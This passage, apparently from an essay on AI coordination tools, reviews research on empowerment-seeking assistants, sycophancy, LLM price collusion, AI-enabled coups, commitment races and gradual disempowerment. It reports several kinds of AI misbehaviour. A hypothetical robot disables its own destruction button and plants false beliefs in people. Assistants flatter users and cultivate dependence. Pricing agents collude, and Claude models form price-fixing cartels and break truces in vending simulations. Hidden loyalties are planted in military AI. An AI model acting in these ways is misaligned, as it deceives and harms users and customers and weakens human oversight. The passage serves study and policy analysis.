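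Some of the predicted behaviour is attractive. In one calculation, where a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the robot would ask for one confirmation before obeying. It would also make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

Other predictions are worrying. In most of the cases that Heitzig and Potham analysed, the robot would leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. Aguirre gives humans' ability to shut a system down as an example of a property worth proving, so a robot built to increase human power could fail his test for a tool. The robot might also give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them reach their goals. With the stag hunt payoffs, it could tell Alder that Birch was certain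 to be careful, and tell Birch the same about Alder. Both might then be careful, but if either found out, it would have no reason to trust the robot again. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for such false beliefs and call for independent experts to attack the whole approach.

They also suggest that the robot could gradually learn which goals people really have and give those more weight. This would solve the broom cupboard problem, but it would bring back some of the guessing about what people want.

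### A coding assistant that stops early

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block that starts well but later relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The researchers wanted an assistant to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

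Their training method needs only existing programs and no human ratings:

1. Take a program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate how likely the next piece of the program is, given what comes before the cut.
3. Extend the piece until its total probability falls below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that piece and then stop.

Predictable text carries little information about how the program will turn out, so a person has little influence while typing it. Once the assistant has typed it for them, their next action has more influence. The method is only loosely tied to the original measure, because it relies on a rough estimate of an upper limit on effective empowerment.

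In the main test, 18 people each used this assistant for 15 minutes and an untrained version of the same model for another 15, without knowing which was which. The untrained version was limited to short suggestions. Fourteen people said they would rather use the trained one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained version, and its suggestions were about half as long, so people had a third as much text to read. They accepted 8.1% of the trained version's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained version's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained one.

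People liked the assistant and wasted less effort on it, but these results don't show that they solved more problems or became better programmers. Part of the benefit may also have come from training of any kind, since the assistant it was compared with had none. A simulation helps address that doubt. When another language model played the programmer on 554 problems, the new method did better than assistants trained on pieces of fixed or random length. But the simulation could not test whether people get bored or forget how to code, and all the problems came from programming competitions.

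The method also assumes that people are better off without predictable work. This suits an experienced programmer, but a beginner may need to write the predictable parts many times before they become easy.

### When help for one person weakens another

Most of these experiments involved one assistant and one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander whom the assistant had no instructions to help. Their simulated worlds were grids of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes, where the user and the bystander each kept walking to new goals. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether the bystander had less control than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost control,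 out of 100 for each row:

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants aimed to harm the bystander. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box to free them because doing so did nothing for the user. When it could freeze people, the goal-serving assistant froze the bystander whenever they came near the user. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this, apparently because its training had accounted for a bystander who moved at random.

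So when the assistant was powerful, empowering the user was much safer for others than serving the user's goal, but it still weakened the bystander in more than a quarter of layouts. Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the assistant that empowered only the user had weakened the bystander, this change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached noticeably fewer goals as a result. A company may not want to buy an assistant that gives up some of the company's advantage to help a rival, so Birch could not count on Alder to choose one.

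### What assistants do to judgment now

Companies train today's AI assistants partly on what users like, and users like agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In every case the forum had decided that they had, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

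The researchers then tested how such flattery affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants each spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own life with an AI. Half used a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and half used one that did not endorse them. On a seven-point scale, the flattered group rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right, and half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Another experiment with 804 people, using imaginary conflicts, found larger effects in the same direction.

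The participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more, and were more willing to use it again. They gave these ratings straight after a conversation, so the ratings don't show whether people became dependent or stayed angry with their friends. But they matter for coordination, because if the chief executives of Alder and Birch both describe their dispute to assistants like these, each may return to the talks surer of being right and less ready to give way. Nobody has tested this in business negotiations.

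How often people hand over their judgment in ordinary use is a separate matter. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare:

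| What the researchers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

At the first rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 severe cases. Moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, the most common subject. Some users asked for the exact wording of messages to partners and relatives, sent the messages, and later regretted it. Users who had adopted conspiracy theories mostly continued to believe them.

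The figures are rough. The classifier usually came within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels. The researchers could see only single conversations, so they missed any harm that users did not mention or notice. They also had no comparison with people who took the same problem to a friend or a search engine. Among conversations that users chose to rate, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people giving ratings had changed.

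### Skills lost and gained

Losing a skill does not always make someone less powerful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The loss matters when people need the skill to check the AI, or when the AI is unavailable.

Doctors may need their skill for both reasons. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may also have changed.

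An experiment in a Turkish high school provides stronger evidence. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 students different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI. In a later exam without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. Another group used a version that held back the answers and gave hints written with teachers' help. They did 127% better in practice than students without AI and about as well in the exam, so the hints prevented the harm but didn't make the students more capable.

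A carefully designed AI tutor can produce better results. Gregory Kestin and colleagues taught two physics lessons to 194 Harvard students, who took one at home with such a tutor and the other in an interactive class. They typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. They were tested immediately after the lessons, so the study doesn't show how long the advantage lasted. Both experiments used chatbots based on GPT-4, which is far less capable than the models of late 2026. However, a stronger model that gives away better answers could leave students with even less reason to work things out.

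### What a product would have to optimise

A company that wanted its assistant to empower people would have to measure what they can do and understand some time after using it. It could randomly assign users to get either full answers or hints, then compare how the two groups handle a new problem a month later. To evaluate advice, it could ask users weeks later whether they still agree with what they did, and check whether the beliefs they took away were true. Most companies can get a thumbs-up or a finished task within minutes, so those are much easier to optimise.

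Task completion is a poor substitute because the quickest way to finish a task is often for the AI to do it instead of the user. A company that tracked only practice scores would have considered the Turkish students' chatbot a success.

Approval and engagement have a different problem. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) analyses it with a model of an AI that can only give advice. The user follows the advice some fraction of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. In each round, the AI can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance. Users who rely on the AI more also rate it more highly.

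In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 points now and raises it by about 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In a conversation of 15 rounds, the later gains from a first-round message total 0.097, so the AI does best by simply being helpful. With 16 rounds they total 0.102, and building reliance becomes worthwhile. The same AI with the same reward therefore misbehaves only in long conversations, and a test of single answers before release would not reveal this.

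The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own. But it shows why memory, which makes an assistant more useful, also makes dependence more profitable. Oberman considers two safeguards. Wiping the assistant's memory often enough removes the incentive to encourage dependence, and a fixed limit on its influence protects some of the user's control. Both make the assistant less helpful, and neither can undo decisions users have already made on its advice.

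There is some evidence of this pull in real products. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, judgments or actions. Approval fell well below average when users showed signs of regretting what they had done, but by then the assistant had already given its advice. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had built to score answers during training and favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. In 360 invented conversations, choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share that took over the user's judgment, so a developer who wants to reduce that share has to train for it directly.

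Tests for this purpose have started to appear. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes one in which a simulated student asks for guidance without the answer, and the assistant scores well if it gives useful background but leaves the solution to the student. The test is inexpensive enough to run on every new model, but it measures only what the assistant writes, not whether a person learns anything. Withholding answers would also be wrong in some conversations. Someone filling in a tax form may not want to learn tax law, and an assistant that insisted on teaching it would take that decision away from them. The assistant would have to ask which skills the user wants to keep, and then sometimes withhold an answer that the user would have rated highly when in a hurry.

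## Collusion, coercion and other harmful uses

Alder and Birch could use the same delegates to negotiate either a pause or an agreement to keep their prices high, and the same escrow and auditors to enforce it. Both deals commit competitors to hold back, but customers pay for the price agreement. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) warns that better cooperation can harm people outside the group and undermine competition that benefits society. Low prices, for example, depend on a coordination failure among sellers, who would all earn more if they all charged more but who each gain by undercutting the rest.

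### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Some AI agents overcome this failure without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two language models set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Before each round, each agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and could communicate only through their prices.

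With GPT-4, prices settled above the competitive level, meaning the price at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price alone. The researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, over 21 runs. Each unit cost the firms 1 to make:

| | Price | Profit per firm, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.2 agents, on average | 1.79 | 27.2 |
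| One owner controlling both firms | 1.92 | 33.8 |

Fear of retaliation can keep prices high. Under the experiment's demand formula, a firm earns 33.8 per round when it and its rival both charge 1.92. If it cuts its price to about 1.66, it earns about 41.2 in that round. If the rival responds and both prices fall to the competitive level, the firm then earns 22.3 per round. It has gained about 7.4 once and loses 11.5 in every later round.

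The GPT-4 agents' written plans rarely mentioned price wars, but 221 of the 239 sentences that did were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans could affect prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 0.04, and they fell by about the same amount when the sentence was about undercutting the rival instead. Prices were also lower, though still above the competitive level, when the agents' instructions mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales. A shopkeeper could easily miss all this, because when asked, GPT-4 replied that it would not help sellers collude.

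This kind of collusion weakens when the sellers differ or become more numerous. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran similar markets with the model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and others to care only about the present:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
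| One patient agent and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the smaller model followed the larger one's lead, and prices still ended 21% too high.

How a company sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the rival's past prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Other agents received summaries of their own past profits and, every 25 rounds, chose how often to charge each possible price. Their prices moved towards the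 competitive level. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

All these markets were simulated. Real companies have begun to use language models for pricing, but too recently for large-scale public data to exist.

### Cartels that talk

Agents that can send each other messages have colluded openly. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, reported one case in February 2026. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival vending-machine operators and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked". In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 for Claude Opus 4.8. Models in the vending-machine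 test are instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. This invites misconduct, but a careless company could write the same instruction.

According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 recognised that price fixing could break American competition law but later moved towards similar schemes. It also broke 11 truces across all the runs.

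Such cheating protects customers, and coordination technology could end it. Each cartel member could place money in escrow and let a confidential auditor read its sales records. Any member that secretly cut its prices would lose its deposit, and none would have to show its books to the others. Automated negotiation might also enable collusion in markets with five sellers, where the agents that Keppo and colleagues tested failed to sustain it without communicating.

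*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes adapting the methods authorities use against human cartels. One is leniency, which spares the first cartel member to confess. It would give companies a reason to report their own agents' cartels, provided the companies know what their agents have been doing.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

A military officer might join a coup if enough others did, but asking them is dangerous because any of them could report the officer who asked. A secret matching service could collect conditional pledges and reveal the names only when enough officers had signed. This is an assurance contract like the one for the flood barrier, and protesters against a dictator could use one too.

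Suppose everyone who knows of a plot has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 50 people then stays secret about 8% of the time. If better vetting and secure communication cut each person's chance to 1%, the figure rises to about 60%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only three people, it stays secret 86% of the time even at the original 5%.

People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse their orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that obedient AI able to do those jobs would remove this check. A head of state might replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone who helped to build military AI might hide a loyalty in it that emerged only after the army depended on it. A few people at a leading laboratory might also keep its most capable systems to themselves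 and use them to plan a takeover or break into other computers. The proposed defences include training AI to refuse such requests, checking it for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best systems so that the institutions can check each other.

These scenarios are arguments about AI that could take over an army's work, which no AI has yet done. There is some evidence on whether current models refuse to help people take power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 models requests for help gaining power, in settings from workplace rivalries to government. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, and 23.6% of requests to take it from someone else. They refused 13.8% of requests to take power from a single person and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society.

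A higher refusal rate would not always be better, because some ways of taking power are legitimate, such as a promotion that displaces one's boss. The requests also did not specify a method, so the results do not show that a model would help with an armed coup. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning and sent each request only once.

Plotters can choose the most obedient model, so the differences between models matter more to them than the average refusal rate. Across all the requests, including some that shifted no power, models' refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%. People who control a model's training can remove its refusals altogether. Refusals are therefore a better defence against ordinary customers than against conspirators inside a laboratory or a government.

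### Threats that bind

Tools that make promises believable also make threats believable. Suppose a hacker locks files worth $100,000 to a company and demands $60,000 for the key. Paying makes sense only if the company thinks it has more than a 60% chance of getting the files back. An escrow program that released the money only if the key worked would make recovering the files after payment nearly certain. More victims would pay, which would encourage more attacks.

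*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses ransomware as an example and also discusses AI-controlled weapons. A state could use them to threaten automatic retaliation if a rival failed to meet complicated demands. That might deter an attack, but a false alarm could start a war before any human could stop it.

Binding threats also reward whoever makes them first. Suppose Alder and Birch must divide ten data centres, and neither gets any unless they agree. Each can install a program that irrevocably rejects any offer of fewer than eight. As before, Alder's payoff comes first:

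| | Birch stays flexible | Birch commits to eight |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder stays flexible** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Alder commits to eight** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

If Alder commits first and Birch knows it, Birch does best to accept two. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats this use of commitment as a possible form of coercion, because it limits the other side's options. The paper also notes that, with the same ability, AI assistants could find binding agreements that people would not discover face to face.

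Each company therefore wants to commit before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that this could push AI systems into commitments they had not thought through, with disastrous results. If Alder and Birch cannot see each other's choices and are equally likely to commit, each commits 60% of the time in equilibrium. Both commit 36% of the time, in which case neither gets anything. Each gets 3.2 data centres on average, compared with five if both stayed flexible.

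One proposed remedy is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. If both companies demanded eight out of ten, they would see the clash and could withdraw. But each would want the other to withdraw first, so the delay could start a new race. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* offered a more general solution, but in April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. They still think the method could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster, but the two companies' demands overlap by six.

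Commitment races remain a theoretical concern, but a tool's design can reduce the danger. Courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that someone signed under threat, but a program that pays out automatically cannot detect the threat. Letting an arbitrator block payments agreed to under threat would be safer. This protection is weakest between governments, which may not accept any arbitrator's authority.

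### The dilemma of background networking

Forethought's sketch of background networking describes a way to connect people who could help each other but often never meet. Users would let an AI helper read their social media posts, searches and chatbot conversations. The helper would turn these into a private profile of what they want and can offer, and ask about anything unclear. Helpers would then search a shared registry of wishes, seeing only enough about each possible match to judge whether to pursue it. If a match looked promising, they would notify the people concerned or start the first conversation.

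An engineer at Birch who was worried about its safety tests could use the registry to find colleagues who shared the concern. But if Birch's managers could search it, they could find the engineers first. A government could search for dissidents in the same way, and a fraudster for lonely people. Letting only matched people see each other's entries would protect the engineer, but it would also protect a thief looking for a bank employee willing to help with a robbery.

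Forethought suggests a filter that decides who can see which data, but is not sure how best to solve the problem. A filter with access to only part of their profiles would have trouble telling the engineer from the thief, since both want to contact insiders without their employers knowing. A filter with full access could tell them apart, but whoever controlled it could spy on everyone. Birch's managers could also set up a fake profile, posing as a worried engineer, and wait for replies, just as the police could pose as a corrupt bank employee. Limiting each verified person to one profile and a few searches would slow this down, but a patient employer could still do it.

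### Which versions are safer

Forethought accepts that coordination technology could help cartels, criminals and coup plotters. It proposes developing versions that favour defence rather than speeding up the whole field. It argues that the benefits are very large and include helping the rest of society organise against these abuses. It also thinks that someone is almost certain to build the tools eventually, so people who start early can influence their design and make them widely available. But it is not confident about which versions are best, and says it has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else.

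The claim that someone will build the tools anyway supports shaping them more than speeding them up, because a tool that arrives a year sooner gives both honest users and cartels an extra year of use. The claim is weakest for confidential monitoring, which Forethought thinks commercial incentives alone may not fund. A charity that funded it could give criminals a tool years before they would otherwise have had it.

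Three features help to identify safer versions. If outsiders can see that a group is using a tool, they have a chance to respond. If a tool helps large groups more than small ones, it is less likely to help a few people exploit everyone else. And if access is broad, the intended victims can use it too. The ratings below are inferences from how the tools would work, since nobody has measured their misuse:

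| Tool | Can outsiders see its use? | Do large groups gain more? | Would access be broad? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitation with a public record | Yes | Yes | Probably, if someone pays for large groups | Low |
| Public notes and forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
| AI oversight of public institutions | Yes, if it publishes findings | Yes | Only if citizens can see the results | Fairly low |
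| Charter tech | Not necessarily | Unclear | Depends on the provider | Low if widespread, high if not |
| Automated negotiation | Usually not | Unclear | Yes, but the best models may cost more | Medium |
| Background networking | No | Perhaps | Depends on the provider | High until someone solves the privacy problem |
| Confidential monitoring with binding penalties | No | No | Expensive at first | High |

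Forethought judges that transparent facilitation and widely deployed charter tech have low potential for misuse. This judgment is better supported for facilitation, because a few conspirators can already talk in private and gain little from software that helps hundreds of people reach a decision in public. An organiser can still steer the result through the prompt, but a public record gives opponents a chance to notice.

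Charter tech is harder to judge because it identifies weaknesses in rules. An analysis that helped a parliament find a loophole in its constitution would also show a president how to exploit it. Broad access helps only if the parliament can close the loophole before the president uses it, and amending a constitution usually takes longer.

Helping large groups coordinate can also have mixed effects. Dispersed citizens find it harder to organise than a small clique with a clear interest, so easier coordination could help them catch up. But it could also help five sellers form a cartel where before only two or three could sustain one.

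The ratings in the table apply to services rather than software. A public facilitation website may be safe, but anyone who gets its code could run a private copy with no public record. Developers therefore have less control over misuse after they release a tool's code than while they run the tool themselves.

Alder and Birch need confidential monitoring and binding penalties, the riskiest combination in the table. They could make it safer by publishing their agreement and the questions they give the auditor, while keeping their data secret. Regulators could then confirm that the companies had agreed to pause training, not to raise prices. A price-fixing cartel could not publish its real terms without exposing itself, though it could still run its own auditor in secret.

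## Whether better tools would produce a coordinated civilisation

Suppose developers build the safer versions of these tools and people use them widely. A society with good forecasts, cheap negotiation and honest auditors might still destroy itself. Raymond Douglas (2025), in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, gives the main argument that it could avoid this. The argument has four premises:

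1. Almost nobody wants the world to end.
2. If people end it anyway, they will have misunderstood their situation, failed to act together, or lost control of their institutions.
3. Above some level of competence at these three things, which may be high, a society could remove most of the risk of destroying itself.
4. As AI becomes more dangerous, it will also make improvements possible that are large enough to reach that level.

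Douglas concludes that making society more competent might deserve even higher priority than technical alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Partial progress would still help, and people can build many of the tools without anyone's permission.

One commenter doubted the third premise because new dangers will keep appearing and the work of handling them may never end. Douglas agreed, and described the goal instead as a tipping point. A society past that point would be competent enough to see that it should become more competent, and would keep solving problems as they arose.

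A society with a 1% chance of catastrophe every year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century, and less than a 1% chance of lasting five. If the risk instead starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the society has about a 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

Nobody has shown that such a tipping point exists, and the history of voting gives some reason for doubt. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that researchers have known for decades of much better voting methods than electing whoever gets the most votes. Major institutions have hardly used them, because a new method would shift the balance of power.

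### People who would take the risk

Douglas admits that some people would accept a substantial risk of catastrophe if faster research might save them or their families. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) defends a version of this view. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. When he counts only the interests of people now alive, going ahead is often the better choice in his models, even if catastrophe is quite likely.

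Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years, but would live another 400 if superintelligence arrived safely. On life expectancy alone, the gamble is worthwhile if the risk of death is below 90%, since a 10% chance of 400 years averages out to 40. Bostrom stresses that other factors matter too, and that he has not analysed which choice would minimise the risk to humanity's future. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

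Better forecasts would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what matters. Negotiation might help a little, since people who want cures could accept a halt to more capable general AI in return for heavy spending on narrow medical AI. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would probably still allow narrow medical AI.

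People who want power are harder to satisfy. Forethought argues that the leading country should prefer to share the enormous gains from superintelligence, because a guaranteed 80% of them is better than an 80% chance of all of them. That should persuade a government that wants wealth or security, but not a leader who mainly wants to have no rivals. So the first premise is true but too weak for the argument, because a person can dread catastrophe and still accept a 10% chance of it.

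### Dangers that nobody understands

A united society can also make a fatal mistake. One of Douglas's commenters imagined a world in which the first AI able to prove a famous mathematical conjecture would destroy the Sun. People who didn't know this might unanimously agree to build it. Douglas accepted that his short list of failures had skipped over a lot.

He could call this a failure of understanding, which the second premise covers. But almost any accident is a failure of understanding in that sense, so the argument would depend mostly on the fourth premise, and AI would need to reveal such dangers in time. Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that it would. If people can already describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence, so nobody can describe beforehand the routes that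 only a superintelligence could find. Even experts can misjudge what is possible, as Admiral William Leahy, who knew explosives well, did when he said the atomic bomb would never go off.

Coordination can still reduce the harm from ignorance. When Alder sees a result it doesn't understand, it can risk stopping to investigate only if it expects Birch to stop too.

### Better-organised enemies

Another commenter asked why the tools would not produce a few factions that are well informed and internally peaceful, but each wrong about something important and "at each other's throats". This could easily happen, because tools that a group can adopt alone are likely to spread faster than tools that rivals must agree to share.

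In the example of two states disputing a territory, a deal was possible if their estimates of A's chance of winning differed by less than 20 percentage points. If better organisation let each state fight at half the cost, a difference of 10 points would be enough to rule out a deal. Tools that make each side more effective can therefore make war more likely, unless other tools bring their estimates closer together.

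### The internet comparison

The internet also made it much easier to find people, share facts and organise. A third commenter said that someone in 1980 who was told about both the internet and the language models of 2025 would have expected the internet to do far more for cooperation. In practice, the internet made some things better and others worse.

A commenter who went online in the early 1990s remembered the internet as surprisingly cooperative, a place where reputation mattered. The commenter said it got worse some time after Facebook's launch, when companies started measuring engagement and learned that rage increased it. AI assistants face similar pressure, because people in experiments preferred the versions that flattered them.

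Douglas expects current AI to make things both better and worse by default. He gives three reasons why deliberate effort might achieve more this time:

- The dangers are more obvious, and the head of an AI laboratory is more likely to fear causing extinction than the head of a social network is to worry about harming society.
- A few companies control the most powerful AI, which may make its development easier to steer.
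- Much of the benefit could come from helping a small number of powerful decision-makers, rather than changing how billions of people behave.

The last reason is the most convincing, because a tool for six companies does not have to compete for the public's attention. But the concentration of power that makes AI easier to steer also makes it easier for a few people to do so in their own interest.

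### Can people steer their institutions?

Douglas warns that society may face a "civilizational alignment problem". Institutions, like AI systems, can drift from their purpose, resist correction or become too complicated to oversee.

A commenter replied that institutions behave better than this comparison suggests. The US Federal Reserve pursues high employment and stable prices within the law. If someone built an AI that could do the same job and was equally willing to accept correction, people would say that alignment had been solved. The commenter still thought institutions might be harder to fix than AI, because researchers can copy an AI, test it thousands of times and retrain it when it misbehaves, which they can't do with a central bank.

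Douglas points out that replacing the bank with a well-behaved AI would not avoid the difficulty. Somebody would still have to decide what the AI should aim for. If an institution decides, people must still steer that institution, and if the AI combines everyone's preferences, people must agree on how it should combine them.

### What bargaining cannot do

Krier, who wants AI delegates to settle most everyday conflicts, concedes that they can do little about someone who intends to release a deadly pathogen, because such a person is not looking for a deal. He also says that no market can price a "recipe for ruin", a discovery that would let a single actor threaten civilisation, so the state must forbid its use.

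Nielsen defines such a recipe as one simple and cheap enough for an ordinary person or small group to follow. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people are likely to find one eventually. Some would be harmless in a prepared society, just as a virus is harmless where everyone is immune. For others, the only defence might be to suppress the research that leads to them.

Near-universal agreement does not protect against a recipe for ruin. If one person in 100 million tried to use it each year, there would be about 80 attempts a year in a world of 8 billion. A state that stopped 99% of them would still face a 55% chance each year that at least one succeeded. To reduce that chance to 1%, it would have to stop all but one attempt in 8,000.

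Such a state would need great power, and Krier also concedes that rulers cannot credibly promise not to abuse their power later, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. He hopes that public records of what agents have negotiated would make theft and bribery politically damaging, and that automated audits would expose corruption. These measures help only while officials still fear voters or courts.

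Seb Krier says that the "rules of the game" will matter more once people can carry out their wishes easily (*Seb Krier*, Marginal Revolution, 2026). A slow bureaucracy delays good orders, but it also protects citizens from bad ones, and AI could remove that protection.

Douglas wants governments to be better able to prevent disasters and citizens better able to oversee governments. One commenter feared that safety might require people to live almost like drones in a hive. Douglas thinks this unlikely unless the world is extremely vulnerable, because society would have to prohibit only a limited number of things, though he does expect some concentration of power.

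### If institutions stop needing people

In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually and permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government, even without a coup or rogue AI. States and companies serve people partly because they depend on their work and taxes, and that incentive weakens if AI replaces that work. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this.

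Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's work. A strike by half the workforce would cut revenue by 40%. If AI profits supplied most of the revenue and work only 5%, the same strike would cut it by 2.5%. An assurance contract could make either strike easier to organise, but it could not restore the workers' leverage. Coordination tools would therefore be most useful while institutions still depend on people. During that time, people could use the tools to win legal rights, a share of AI profits or lasting control over government.

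Researchers disagree about how much personal AI representatives would help. Ryan Greenblatt, in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), argues that the problem would mostly be solved if everyone had a competitive and loyal representative early enough. The representative could invest its owner's money well and warn when a democracy was about to stop answering to voters.

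Kulveit (2025) replies in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and states will have AI representatives too, and better ones. A person can sometimes outwit a large company today because the company also relies on human brains. A cheap assistant is less likely to outwit the best system a company can buy. The company's AI systems can also share information and pursue one strategy, while millions of personal assistants serve people who want different things. In Anthropic's trial market, people with the weaker model got worse terms and did not seem to notice.

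Coordination tools could narrow the second gap by helping individuals act as a group, which is partly why Kulveit favours developing them. But he thinks people will also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. A critic of Greenblatt's proposal asked what a representative could do for a worker who had nothing left to bargain with. Another commenter answered that the powerful are divided into rival groups, which may need allies. That could help people who still have votes to offer.

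*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, by Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the disempowerment paper, is more hopeful about bargaining among unequal parties. If Alice has 2 units of wealth, Bob has 1, and both double their wealth every year, Bob is always one year behind. This is reassuring about Bob's standard of living, but it requires their wealth to grow at the same rate. If Alice's wealth tripled each year while Bob's doubled, she would have about 115 times as much as he did after ten years, and probably far more influence.

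The tools could also speed up the loss of human influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions might delegate more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow and expensive by comparison. People would then get less practice, lose the ability to judge the results, and finally be unable to challenge them. The argument is theoretical, but the colonoscopy study suggests that skills can fade in this way. Sharma and colleagues add that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win but their AI distorts the values behind their work, important work could drift away from what people want even with humans nominally in charge.

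Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the forces that make it worse and leave out people who notice what is happening, organise and fight back. This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but resistance can fail or turn violent. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious upheaval before the technology arrives.

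Whether the tools slow or hasten disempowerment depends largely on who makes the decisions. A facilitator that helps 40 representatives reach their own decision keeps them practised at deciding, while delegates that decide for them do not. Even people who make their own decisions need more than good advice if they have lost their leverage. Douglas suspects that the best version of his plan may have to give people some direct power as well as help with reasoning, though he says he is unsure how.

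### Rival routes

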